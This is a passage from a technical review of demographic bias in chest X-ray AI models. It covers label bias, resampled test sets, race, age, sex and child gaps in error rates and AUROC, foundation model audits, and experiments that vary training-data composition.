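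Label errors that fall mainly on one group are much harder to correct. If doctors have missed more disease in Black patients, the same shadow will be labeled as disease in a White patient and as "No Finding" in a Black patient, so the network has no consistent rule to learn. Bernhardt and colleagues think having experts relabel the images is the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one.

Biased labels also make measured error rates unreliable. Suppose 100 patients in one group are ill and their radiologists missed 20 of them, so the dataset labels 80 as ill and 20 as "No Finding". A model that reproduces these labels exactly misses the same 20 patients. Its true underdiagnosis rate is 20%, but its measured rate is zero because the test uses the radiologists' labels. A better model that detects illness in all 100 would be scored as having 20 false positives. Researchers can interpret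 a high measured rate as algorithmic underdiagnosis only if they assume that the test labels are right. But the test set is a random part of the same dataset, so the training labels would then be right too, and the model would have had no biased labels to learn from.

This argument works well against the claim that the models absorbed doctors' bias and that the test revealed it, but it is weaker against the simpler claim that the models miss more disease in some groups. A model that copied the doctors imperfectly, leaning towards "No Finding" for everyone in the group, would also give that result to some of the 80 patients labelled as ill, which would raise the measured rate.

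Bernhardt and colleagues add that the labels are noisy for all patients. The software that labelled CheXpert had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "No Finding" when compared with radiologists' annotations, and these errors matter most for the smallest groups.

The second letter, by Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022), states its argument in its title, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in one reply in the same journal. In their original paper, they had already warned that automatic labelling could be a large source of bias, and that the gaps probably came from the data and would appear with any algorithm. They had also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where prevalence differs, because patients the model misses are harmed either way. So both sides accept that the labels may be biased.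 The open question is whether a higher false positive rate on "No Finding" should be called algorithmic underdiagnosis when its cause is unknown.

### Resampled test sets

Glocker and colleagues measured how much of the gap comes from the mix of patients. They trained DenseNet-121 on their CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR samples and set each threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test sets with replacement so that the three race groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same disease prevalence. They did not change the model or its threshold.

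| Test set and label | Rate | White | Asian | Black | White, resampled | Asian, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, No Finding | FPR | 19% | 17% | 25% | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| MIMIC-CXR, No Finding | Sensitivity | 75% | 74% | 80% | 74% | 73% | 77% |
| CheXpert, No Finding | FPR | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CheXpert, No Finding | Sensitivity | 79% | 80% | 84% | 80% | 79% | 81% |
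| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | FPR | 22% | 20% | 15% | 22% | 22% | 16% |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | Sensitivity | 84% | 84% | 79% | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | FPR | 21% | 19% | 16% | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Sensitivity | 77% | 78% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 72% |

For "No Finding", the false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate, meaning the share of scans with a finding that the model labels as having none. On the original MIMIC-CXR test set, this rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. Resampling reduced the gap from six percentage points to one in MIMIC-CXR and from three points to zero in CheXpert.

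Resampling the test set so that illness is equally common in each group cannot by itself change the share of ill patients a model wrongly clears, because that share is calculated only from ill patients. Resampling probably narrows the gap by changing which ill patients are in the test set. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, about 38% of White patients' scans with some finding have the pleural effusion label, compared with 26% of Black patients' scans. Effusions seem to be hard for a model to miss. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their models wrongly cleared were less likely than other ill patients to have an effusion, and more likely to have a lung lesion. If effusions are easier to detect, the ill Black patients at this hospital had, on average, diseases that are harder to see. That would explain the gap, but the gap would remain for the hospital's actual patients, who are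 the ones in the original test set.

The effusion results changed much less. After resampling, the model still missed 20% of effusions in Black patients and 15% in White patients in MIMIC-CXR, and 28% and 22% in CheXpert. Black patients also had fewer false alarms. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are in fact worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The resampled AUROCs support this in CheXpert (0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients) but not in MIMIC-CXR (0.90 and 0.89).

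Resampling with replacement duplicates images from small groups, which adds no information but can narrow confidence intervals. For "No Finding" in Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.84 to 0.88 on the original test set and from 0.84 to 0.85 on the resampled one. The narrower interval probably overstates the precision of the estimate.

Glocker and colleagues also tested the model trained on CheXpert on MIMIC-CXR's patients, and the model trained on MIMIC-CXR on CheXpert's patients. The gaps stayed nearly the same. On MIMIC-CXR's patients, both models classified 25% of ill Black patients' scans as healthy, compared with 19% of ill White patients' scans. They take this as a sign that the gaps come from the composition of the test set. This is decent evidence, but both models learned from American hospitals' reports that the same software had turned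 into labels, so a bias in the software would affect both.

The choice of error rate can reverse which group looks worse off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated the share of patients labelled healthy by the model who were actually ill. By this measure, the model did better for women than for men and for younger than for older patients, the reverse of the pattern in underdiagnosis rates. The same reversal appears for race in Glocker and colleagues' figures. In their MIMIC-CXR test set, 29% of White patients' scans and 36% of Black patients' scans have the "No Finding" label. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply that about 38% of the White patients' scans that the model labelled healthy had some finding, against 36% of the Black patients'. When prevalence differs between groups, only a perfect model can equalise this measure and both error rates at once.

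### Gaps in ranking and gaps at the threshold

As the earlier example with nine patients showed, shifting a group's scores changes its error rates but not its AUROC. Normal distributions make the size of the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that in group A, healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ill patients' scores follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In group B, every score is 0.3 higher. For normal distributions the AUROC depends only on the distance between the two means and on the spread:

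$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the mean scores of healthy and ill patients. Adding 0.3 to both means does not change the AUROC, so it is 0.92 in both groups, but their error rates differ at a shared threshold of 1.16. The table also includes a group C, whose scores are not shifted but whose ill patients are harder to recognise.

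| Group | Mean score, healthy | Mean score, ill | AUROC | Threshold | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 80% | 12% |
| B | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 87% | 19.5% |
| B | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 1.46 | 80% | 12% |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 63% | 12% |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 80% | 25% |

Raising group B's threshold to 1.46 gives it exactly group A's error rates. No threshold gives group C those error rates. Lowering group C's threshold detects more of its ill patients but doubles its false alarms.

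Differences in prevalence alone could produce a shift like group B's. For a patient with score $x$ in group A, and a prevalence $\pi$, the log-odds of being ill are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2x - 2 + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In MIMIC-CXR, the prevalence of effusion is 16% among Black patients' scans and 27% among White patients'. Going from the lower prevalence to the higher one raises the last term by 0.66, the same effect as adding 0.33 to $x$. A network that picked up any feature correlated with race could therefore lower its training loss by scoring White patients higher for effusion. It would then have a higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate in White patients, which is the pattern Glocker and colleagues found. Resampling the test set would not undo the shift, because it leaves the scores unchanged. Showing whether networks actually do this requires other kinds of test.

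### Race gaps in 117 models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether race gaps usually appear in how well models rank patients or in their error rates at a chosen threshold. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on each of nine public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features, making 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, chosen to give 80% sensitivity on the validation set.

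They measured the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest values. This difference can never be negative, so chance will make it larger than zero even if a model works equally well for every group. To estimate the effect of chance, they resampled the test patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together, and recorded the gap between groups that sampling alone produced each time. They counted an observed gap as significant if it was larger than nearly all of these chance gaps, after correcting for the number of models.

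| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Gap needed for significance, before correction (median) | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant race gap in FPR | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR gap, per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |
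| Median FPR gap expected by chance, per 100 | 4 | 3 |

In the example with normal scores, a shift of 0.3 produces an FPR gap of about 7 per 100, and a shift of about 0.46 produces a gap of 12.

Each of the 13 outputs in these models looks for a finding, such as a fracture or an effusion, so a false positive is a false alarm. For "No Finding", a false positive is a missed illness, so reading these models' FPRs as underdiagnosis rates would reverse which group appears disadvantaged. In MIMIC-CXR, White patients had the highest FPR in 75 of the 117 models, while Hispanic patients had the lowest FPR in 89 and the lowest sensitivity in 61. Among patients under 40, the median model gave false alarms on 13% of images for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but it caught only 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients, against 70% in White patients. The direction of this disparity agrees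 with what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found for "No Finding" in the same dataset.

If the gaps come from shifted scores, the group with the fewest false alarms should also have the most missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance. In CheXpert, this happened in 48 models, against 39 expected, which is much weaker support. No race gap in sensitivity was significant in either hospital, perhaps because relatively few images have any given finding.

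The result changed when Lotfinia and colleagues tested patients from all the hospitals together, with 40 of the 117 models showing a significant race gap in AUROC. But all of the Hispanic test patients and three quarters of the Black patients came from Boston, while three quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford. A model that works less well on one hospital's images will therefore seem to work less well for the race groups common there.

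The results barely depended on the encoder. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 encoders of their own, some of them on a subset of MIMIC-CXR with equal numbers of images from each race category. They also included a network with random weights. For each model, they averaged the race gaps in FPR at the two hospitals. The median was 0.092 for the public encoders, 0.096 for the race-balanced ones and 0.093 for the random network. This suggests that the gap comes from something all the models share, such as the test patients, the labels or the training images for the final classifier. Those training images had the ordinary mix of patients for every model, including those with race-balanced pretraining.

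The finding that AUROC does not differ by race is less firm than the count of 0 out of 117 suggests. In MIMIC-CXR, a race gap in AUROC had to be about 0.08 to reach significance, and the median observed gap was 0.06. To see what the test could detect, Lotfinia and colleagues assigned race labels to patients at random and added noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected a typical AUROC gap of 0.04 only about a quarter of the time, and a gap of 0.08 64% of the time. These rates are for both hospitals' patients combined, so the test would probably detect gaps even less often within one hospital. A model could be noticeably worse at ranking Hispanic or Asian patients without this study detecting it.

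The random race labels also revealed a problem with older studies, which often treat every image as independent. Although no real gap could exist between randomly assigned groups, a test that treated images as independent found a "significant" FPR gap 52% of the time. Resampling patients instead reduced this to 5%. When Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed nine published studies, 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or FPR were significant, compared with at most one of 34 gaps in AUROC. Of the 21 error-rate gaps from chest X-ray studies, 16 remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images. Chance therefore probably explains some of the published gaps, but not most of them.

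### Age, insurance and sex

Age gaps are larger than race gaps, and they also appear in how well models rank patients. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant age gap in AUROC in 64 of the 117 models and in FPR in 116. Part of the age gap may be unavoidable, because older patients often have several conditions at once, and one can hide another. Any group with an unusual age mix will also seem to have a gap because of these age differences.

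The results for insurance at first looked much like those for age, with a significant gap in AUROC in 59 models and in FPR in 116. But patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of the images of patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. When the researchers compared insurance groups within the same age band, no AUROC gap was significant and only 18 models had a significant FPR gap. The median FPR gap fell from 0.089 to 0.063, while the gap expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054 because the groups were smaller. Much of the insurance gap is therefore due to age, and what remains is hard to distinguish from chance. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare patients out of their results because of this age difference, but they did not adjust the Medicaid comparison for age.

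The race gaps were more robust. With hospital, X-ray view and age band all fixed, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant race gap in false-positive rate.

Only PadChest had significant gaps in AUROC between women and men, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those were for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), where the AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. Gaps in FPR were common in four of the five datasets and absent in ChestX-ray14. In 102 of the 117 MIMIC-CXR models, the sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed findings, while about 59 would be expected by chance. The evidence that the scores are simply shifted is therefore stronger for sex than for race.

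### A vision-language model against radiologists

Radiologists' mistakes may also vary by patient group. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares radiologists directly with models, mainly CheXzero. CheXzero is a vision-language model, meaning one that learned from images paired with text. It trained on MIMIC-CXR's images and reports without any disease labels. To look for pneumonia, the researchers check whether the model places an image closer to the sentence "The patient has pneumonia" or "The patient has no pneumonia". CheXzero therefore avoids errors from labelling software, but not any bias in the radiologists' reports.

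On CheXpert's 666 expert-labeled test images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three board-certified radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. But the rates at which it missed findings differed more between women and men, old and young patients, and Black and White patients than the radiologists' rates did on average. The largest differences were between White men and Black women.

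The model's gaps may well be larger than the radiologists', but the data cannot support as much certainty as Yang and colleagues report. They give a p-value of about $10^{-206}$ for one of these differences, which 666 images could hardly produce. They probably treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same images as independent observations. Black patients account for about 5% of the CheXpert images they used. At that rate, the test set would have around 36 images of Black patients, and only some of those would show any particular finding.

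On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero showed the same pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found. It was more likely to wrongly label women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients as healthy, and the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The group sizes reported for this analysis match the whole dataset, so it apparently included images on which CheXzero had trained.

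They tested far more findings on 39,053 PadChest images that physicians had labelled, and kept the 48 findings that had more than 100 images and an AUROC of at least 0.7. For 31 of the 48, the share of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple lung nodules. The gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was more than 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings. It was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes through the neck), meaning the model missed all of them in one age group and none in the other.

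Individual gaps from this list are not very reliable. The finding "multiple nodules" appears in 102 images. With about 50 images of each sex and a miss rate of 30%, chance alone could move the gap by 18 points in either direction, so the paper's interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points is far too narrow. Picking the largest of 48 noisy gaps also exaggerates its size, and a gap of 100 points almost certainly means that one of the age groups had only a few images. The overall pattern for age is more convincing, because it appears in nearly every finding and agrees with the other studies.

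Training without disease labels did not consistently narrow the gaps. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a DenseNet that was trained on labels and had about the same AUROC for "No Finding" (0.84, against 0.85 for CheXzero). CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR's test set, but the DenseNet generally had smaller ones on the other four datasets.

### Audits of other foundation models

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, audited a proprietary model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. Outsiders could submit images and receive features, but could not change the network. The auditors trained three classifiers on these features using CheXpert's training images, then compared them with the DenseNet-121 from their earlier study on a resampled test set.

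They measured performance as sensitivity minus FPR, known as Youden's J. J is useful because a simple shift in scores hardly affects it. In the example with normal scores, J is 0.68 for both groups A and B. Relative to each model's average over all groups, J for "No Finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower in women, and J for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower in Black patients. The DenseNet had substantially smaller gaps and better overall performance, but it also had an advantage because all of its layers were trained on CheXpert, while only the final classifiers of the other models were.

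This result and that of Lotfinia and colleagues, who found no significant race gap in ranking for any encoder, can both be right. Under the normal distributions used above, a 7% to 11% fall from a J of 0.55 corresponds to a drop in AUROC of only 0.02 or 0.03, which their test would usually miss.

How developers adapt a foundation model could also matter. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tried three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a public chest X-ray model, to detect eight conditions in MIMIC-CXR. They kept Rad-DINO unchanged. The simplest way put a linear classifier on the model's final summary of the image. Another added a small neural network between the summary and the classifier. The most elaborate, attention pooling, used features from four of Rad-DINO's layers and learned how much weight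 to give each part of the image for each condition.

Attention pooling was the most accurate method for every condition. Compared with the linear classifier, it raised the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.855 for pneumonia and from 0.908 to 0.944 for effusion. The gaps between groups did not shrink consistently as accuracy rose. Attention pooling narrowed the race gap for lung lesions but had consistently larger race gaps for pneumonia. Only the gaps between X-ray views shrank fairly consistently as the method became more elaborate.

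Gupta and colleagues measured only AUROC, not error rates at a threshold, where most of the race gaps in the other studies appear. Their test images may also have been in Rad-DINO's pretraining data. Lotfinia and colleagues found 114,625 of their own 125,992 chest X-ray test images, including most of those from MIMIC-CXR, on the list of images used to pretrain the model. Rad-DINO's pretraining did not use labels, so any overlap is less serious than it would be for an ordinary classifier.

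### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

In MIMIC-CXR, the median model caught 50% of findings in Hispanic patients under 40 and 70% in White patients of the same age. The Hispanic patients might have come to hospital with milder disease, which is harder to see on an X-ray. The models might have learned that findings are less common in patients like them and scored them lower. The radiologists' reports might be less accurate for one of the groups. Or the hospital might have taken the Hispanic patients' X-rays differently, with more standing PA images and fewer bedside ones. Each of these would produce the same gap, and several may be true at once.

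Researchers can hold constant only the variables that a dataset records. Holding age and view constant left most of the race gaps in FPR, but the age bands were broad (under 40, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 or older), so age differences within a band may still affect the results. Most public releases do not include disease severity, ward or body size. Holding more variables constant also shrinks the groups, so a gap must be larger to reach significance. When hospital, view and age were held constant, a race gap in AUROC had to be about 0.14 to be significant.

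The right response also depends on the explanation. If the models have learned the prevalence in each group, a different threshold or different training data could help. If one group's disease is milder and harder to see, a lower threshold would find more of it but also cause more false alarms. If the labels are wrong, equalising the error rates against them could make patients' care less equal.

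Researchers could test the explanation about labels by having radiologists reread the images without knowing the patients' race. To distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 75% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a study needs about 1,100 images with the finding from each group, all from different patients. CheXpert's expert-labelled test set has 666 images in total.

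## Experiments that change who is in the training data

When a model does worse for one group of patients, researchers often suspect that the training data contain too few of them. They can test this by training the same network several times on different mixes of patients. If scarcity is the cause, the group's results should improve as its share grows. The best-known of these experiments varied the share of women in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, which both record patients' sex.

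### Varying the share of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks to recognise 14 findings in ChestX-ray14, using training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. Their main network was DenseNet-121, and they repeated the work with ResNet and Inception-v3 and on a second dataset, CheXpert. They gave the male and female sets the same number of images of each finding, so that a shortage of hernia images in one set, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of sex.

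Larrazabal and colleagues found that models trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. This happened with all three networks and both datasets they tested. The average AUROC for women across all findings was significantly lower with 25% women in the training set than with 50%, but did not differ significantly between 50% and 100%. They therefore recommend mixed datasets as the best choice for both sexes.

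The experiment is less informative about the existing datasets. Women account for 43.5% of ChestX-ray14's images and about 40% of CheXpert's, but the experiment tested no mix between 25% and 50% women. Since the benefit levels off by 50%, the loss at 40% is probably small. The significance tests also compared 20 random splits of the same archive, which overlap heavily. They can show that a difference between mixes is consistent within that archive, but not that it is large or would appear with new patients. AUROC was the only measure, so the experiment could not detect the shifted scores that seem to produce many of the gaps between groups at a shared threshold.

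### Sex gaps that remain at every mix

In Larrazabal and colleagues' results, the model performed worse on women for some findings even when it had trained only on women. One proposed explanation was anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes how the shadow of the breast can hide an opacity near the base of the lung, which is also a problem for human radiologists. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on the same two datasets with a different design.

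| | Larrazabal and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DenseNet-121, ResNet, Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
| Findings per network | 14 | 1 |
| Share of women in training | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| Images per patient | All | One, showing the finding if any does |
| How common each finding is in men and women | Made equal | Left as in the dataset |
| Random splits | 20 | 10 |

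The experiments used one image per patient because the number of images per patient varies so much, up to 184 in ChestX-ray14 and 89 in CheXpert. A few long-term patients can otherwise dominate both training and testing.

For most findings, models did not perform better on whichever sex was the majority in the training data, so the training mix cannot be the only cause of the gaps. With pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in ChestX-ray14, the AUROC was higher for men at every mix, even when all the training images were of women. In CheXpert, it was higher for women. The two datasets come from Maryland and California, where female anatomy is much the same, so anatomy alone cannot explain gaps in opposite directions.

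Weng and colleagues also cropped the lower two fifths off every image, which removed the breasts. AUROC fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap between them did not close. The crop also removed the lower lungs, so the reversal between hospitals is stronger evidence.

Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on equal numbers of men and women from one of two datasets and tested them on the other. The large performance gap between the sexes appeared only on ChestX-ray14's test images, whichever dataset the model had trained on, so the cause is probably in that hospital's patients or labels. Glocker and colleagues found a similar pattern for race when they swapped CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR between training and testing.

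The labels are a plausible cause. Test AUROC was clearly higher when each patient's image was chosen to show the finding, where such an image existed, than when it was chosen at random. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that many images labelled "No Finding" do show disease. Text-mining software can, for example, label a report that says "no change from previous" as "No Finding" even if the previous X-ray showed pneumonia. The effect was larger in ChestX-ray14, which may mean that its labels are worse. But their selection rule would make the test easier even if the labels were perfect. A patient who ever had the finding never serves as a negative example, so the negatives exclude people whose pneumonia had only just cleared, who are hard to classify.

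Treatment may matter too. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in both datasets, models were more likely to call an image free of pneumothorax when it showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. If men's pneumothorax images at one hospital showed drains more often than women's, the models would have a higher AUROC for men there, however many women were in the training set.

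The two studies' results are compatible, though their conclusions differ. Suppose the AUROC for women is 0.80, 0.83 and 0.83 when the training set is 0%, 50% and 100% female, and the AUROC for men is 0.88, 0.88 and 0.85. Including women raises their AUROC by 0.03, consistent with Larrazabal and colleagues, but it stays below men's at every mix, as Weng and colleagues reported for some findings. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop in performance when a sex is underrepresented to structural differences between male and female images, and want regulators to recommend balanced datasets. Weng and colleagues attribute the gaps between the sexes mainly to unidentified properties of each dataset, which balancing would not change. For datasets that are already 40% to 44% female, Weng and colleagues' account seems more useful.

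### Children

Children are much scarcer than women in the public datasets, and their chests differ more than women's from those in a typical training image. Hua, Heller and colleagues measured this scarcity and one of its consequences in *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, a poster on a study that appeared in *Nature Health* in April 2026.

According to AuntMinnie, the team reviewed 203 public datasets covering all kinds of medical scans. A third did not include patients' ages. In the 135 with usable ages, 6,026 of 512,608 patients (1.2%) were children, and only five datasets were specifically for children. Children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in the United States. They are about 22% of the population, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), from Cincinnati Children's, where the study's corresponding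 author works.

The review's ratio of 128 adult X-rays to each child's X-ray covers every part of the body. An earlier version, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), put the ratio at 47 to one across 180 datasets. In that version, 70% of the children's images were hand X-rays from a single collection for estimating bone age. Children's chest X-rays are therefore scarcer than the total for X-rays implies, and the ratio depends heavily on which datasets the reviewers include.

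Ages are also lost when researchers reuse data. Erdman and colleagues found 16 datasets that repackaged older ones. In eight cases the original included ages and the new version had none.

The team trained networks to detect an enlarged heart because a known difference between the anatomy of children and adults predicts the error. Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Healthy children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do, so doctors accept a higher ratio in them. A network that has learned what a normal adult looks like should therefore detect an enlarged heart in some healthy children.

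The team trained a separate network on each of four mostly adult datasets, VinDr-CXR, PadChest, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They set each network's threshold to maximise Youden's J on images from its own dataset, then tested it on X-rays of healthy adults from the same source and of healthy children aged up to 10 from VinDr-PCXR. Among adults, the false positive rate showed no consistent pattern with age. Among children, it was highest in those under two and fell steadily with age, whichever dataset the network had trained on. The correlation between age in years and the false positive rate, after scaling for each network, was −0.928.

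X-rays of small children also tend to have different contrast, partly because hospitals use lower doses. The pattern remained after the team adjusted for this with histogram matching, which changes an image's grey levels so that their distribution matches a reference.

The children all came from one Vietnamese hospital. The move to a new hospital may have raised the false positive rate at every age, but it does not easily explain a steady trend with age within that hospital. The test included only healthy children, so it could not measure sensitivity or AUROC, and no network in it was trained on infants. It shows that adult data are a poor guide to infants' hearts, but not how many infants the training data would need to fix the problem. Adding children of any age may not be enough, since those in ChestX-ray14 and PadChest are mostly older, with almost no infants.

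Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained two ordinary networks and six foundation models on the adults in VinDr-CXR, then tested them on adults and on the children in VinDr-PCXR. The average AUROC over five labels fell from about 0.92 in adults to about 0.78 in children, and every model dropped by more than 0.10. On average, retraining more of a network's layers on the adult images somewhat improved results on the children.

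Some of that fall probably has nothing to do with age. A finding in the adult training set counted as present if any of three radiologists reported it, whereas one radiologist labelled each child's image. Inácio and colleagues also merged three kinds of childhood pneumonia into one label, and lung tumours are so rare in children that the AUROC for them probably depends on a handful of images. An experiment they cite by Tang and colleagues gives better evidence that training on children's images helps. Adding unlabelled X-rays of children to an adult model's training raised its AUROC in children from 0.893 to 0.963.

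### Groups whose share makes little difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied many attributes besides sex. For each attribute, they split the data into two groups and built 11 training sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. Their chest X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, which they compared with tasks using skin photographs, online comments and coloured handwritten digits.

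Alloula and colleagues trained a model on a random sample of MIMIC-CXR, then trained it further on sets with different proportions of older patients. Accuracy for older patients was the same whether the later set contained only older patients or none. This shows that the age mix in a later round of training may not matter, but not that a model can do without older patients altogether, because the first round had already included some. In the skin photographs, by contrast, a model that had trained on no images from one of the source collections was almost 10% less accurate on that collection.

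They also checked whether a group benefits more from a larger share of the training data if it was rare in the first round, if the model was doing badly on it, or if the finding was unusually common or rare in it. None of these three common explanations reliably predicted the benefit. For example, patients with support devices such as tubes made up less than 20% of the first-round images, but a larger share in the second round did not reduce the model's loss on them.

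Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how far apart the two groups are in the features the network has already learned. They measure this with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ give to the same set of outcomes $S$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_S\,|\mu(S)-\nu(S)|$$

The total variation distance between two groups' feature distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, a difference of 0.3 between the means gives a distance of 0.12, and a difference of 2 gives 0.68. Alloula and colleagues prove that if the distance is small among ill patients and among healthy ones, retraining the last layer on a different mix of the groups can do little to improve one group's accuracy specifically.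 The proof does not cover retraining the whole network, but in their experiments on this, groups that were further apart tended to benefit more from a larger share of the training data.

The same pattern may explain why race-balanced pretraining had little effect in Lotfinia and colleagues' experiments. It significantly changed the race gap in false positive rates in only 15 of 78 comparisons, widening it in seven and narrowing it in eight.

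### When more patients should help

A simple formula separates the cases. *Representation Matters*, a 2021 study of group shares in training data, models a network's average error on group $g$ as

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q_g}} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images from the group, $n$ is the number from everyone, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. As *Representation Matters* (2021) reports, the constants vary a good deal. In a set of everyday photographs, almost all the benefit came from a group's own images. In a set of skin images, one group benefited from the other's images and the other did not. The estimates are also unstable, so the formula is better for reasoning than for prediction.

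Suppose both exponents are 0.5, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\tau_g^2$ are 1, and a dataset has 50,000 images, 1,000 from a small group and 40,000 from a large one. Adding 1,000 images of the small group would cut its loss by about 0.009, while adding 1,000 images of the large group would cut that group's loss by only about 0.0001. The gain is large when a group is rare and its own images matter, as with infants. It shrinks if the group looks so much like everyone else that the network learns nearly as much from other people's images.

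Adding images does not reduce the last term, $\delta_g$, which includes the effects of wrong labels and of disease that is hard to see on an X-ray. The formula also does not account for where the threshold falls. If a network scores Black patients lower for effusion because fewer of them have it, adding more Black patients with the same prevalence will only help it learn the difference more precisely. A separate threshold for Black patients would be an easier way to change the error rates.

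Changing the threshold is not always enough, though. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes adult-trained software that had an AUROC of at least 0.97 for every finding in children but detected only half of the pneumothoraces in those aged two or under. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 11% raised that to 60%. The test probably included few infants with a pneumothorax, but the small gain suggests that the software does not recognise the condition well at that age, and training on images of infants might help.

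Adding patients whose labels are biased can make a model worse. Suppose doctors always report a certain shadow in one group but miss it in 20% of the patients who have it in a second group. If the network cannot tell the groups apart, the score that best fits the labels for images with the shadow is $1-0.2s$, where $s$ is the second group's share of those images. Raising that share from 10% to 50% would lower the score from 0.98 to 0.90 for every patient with the shadow, in both groups.

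## Tests at hospitals the model has not seen

Most of the experiments on training data tested each network on other patients from the archive it had trained on. External tests are meant to imitate a model's use at a hospital whose patients are not in that archive.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) introduced a design that later tests followed, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 frontal X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect pneumonia and eight other findings. They trained one network on images from the NIH, one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. They did not train the pneumonia networks on images from the third system, Indiana University's hospitals.

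| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 47 | 63 | 50 |
| Images labelled with pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

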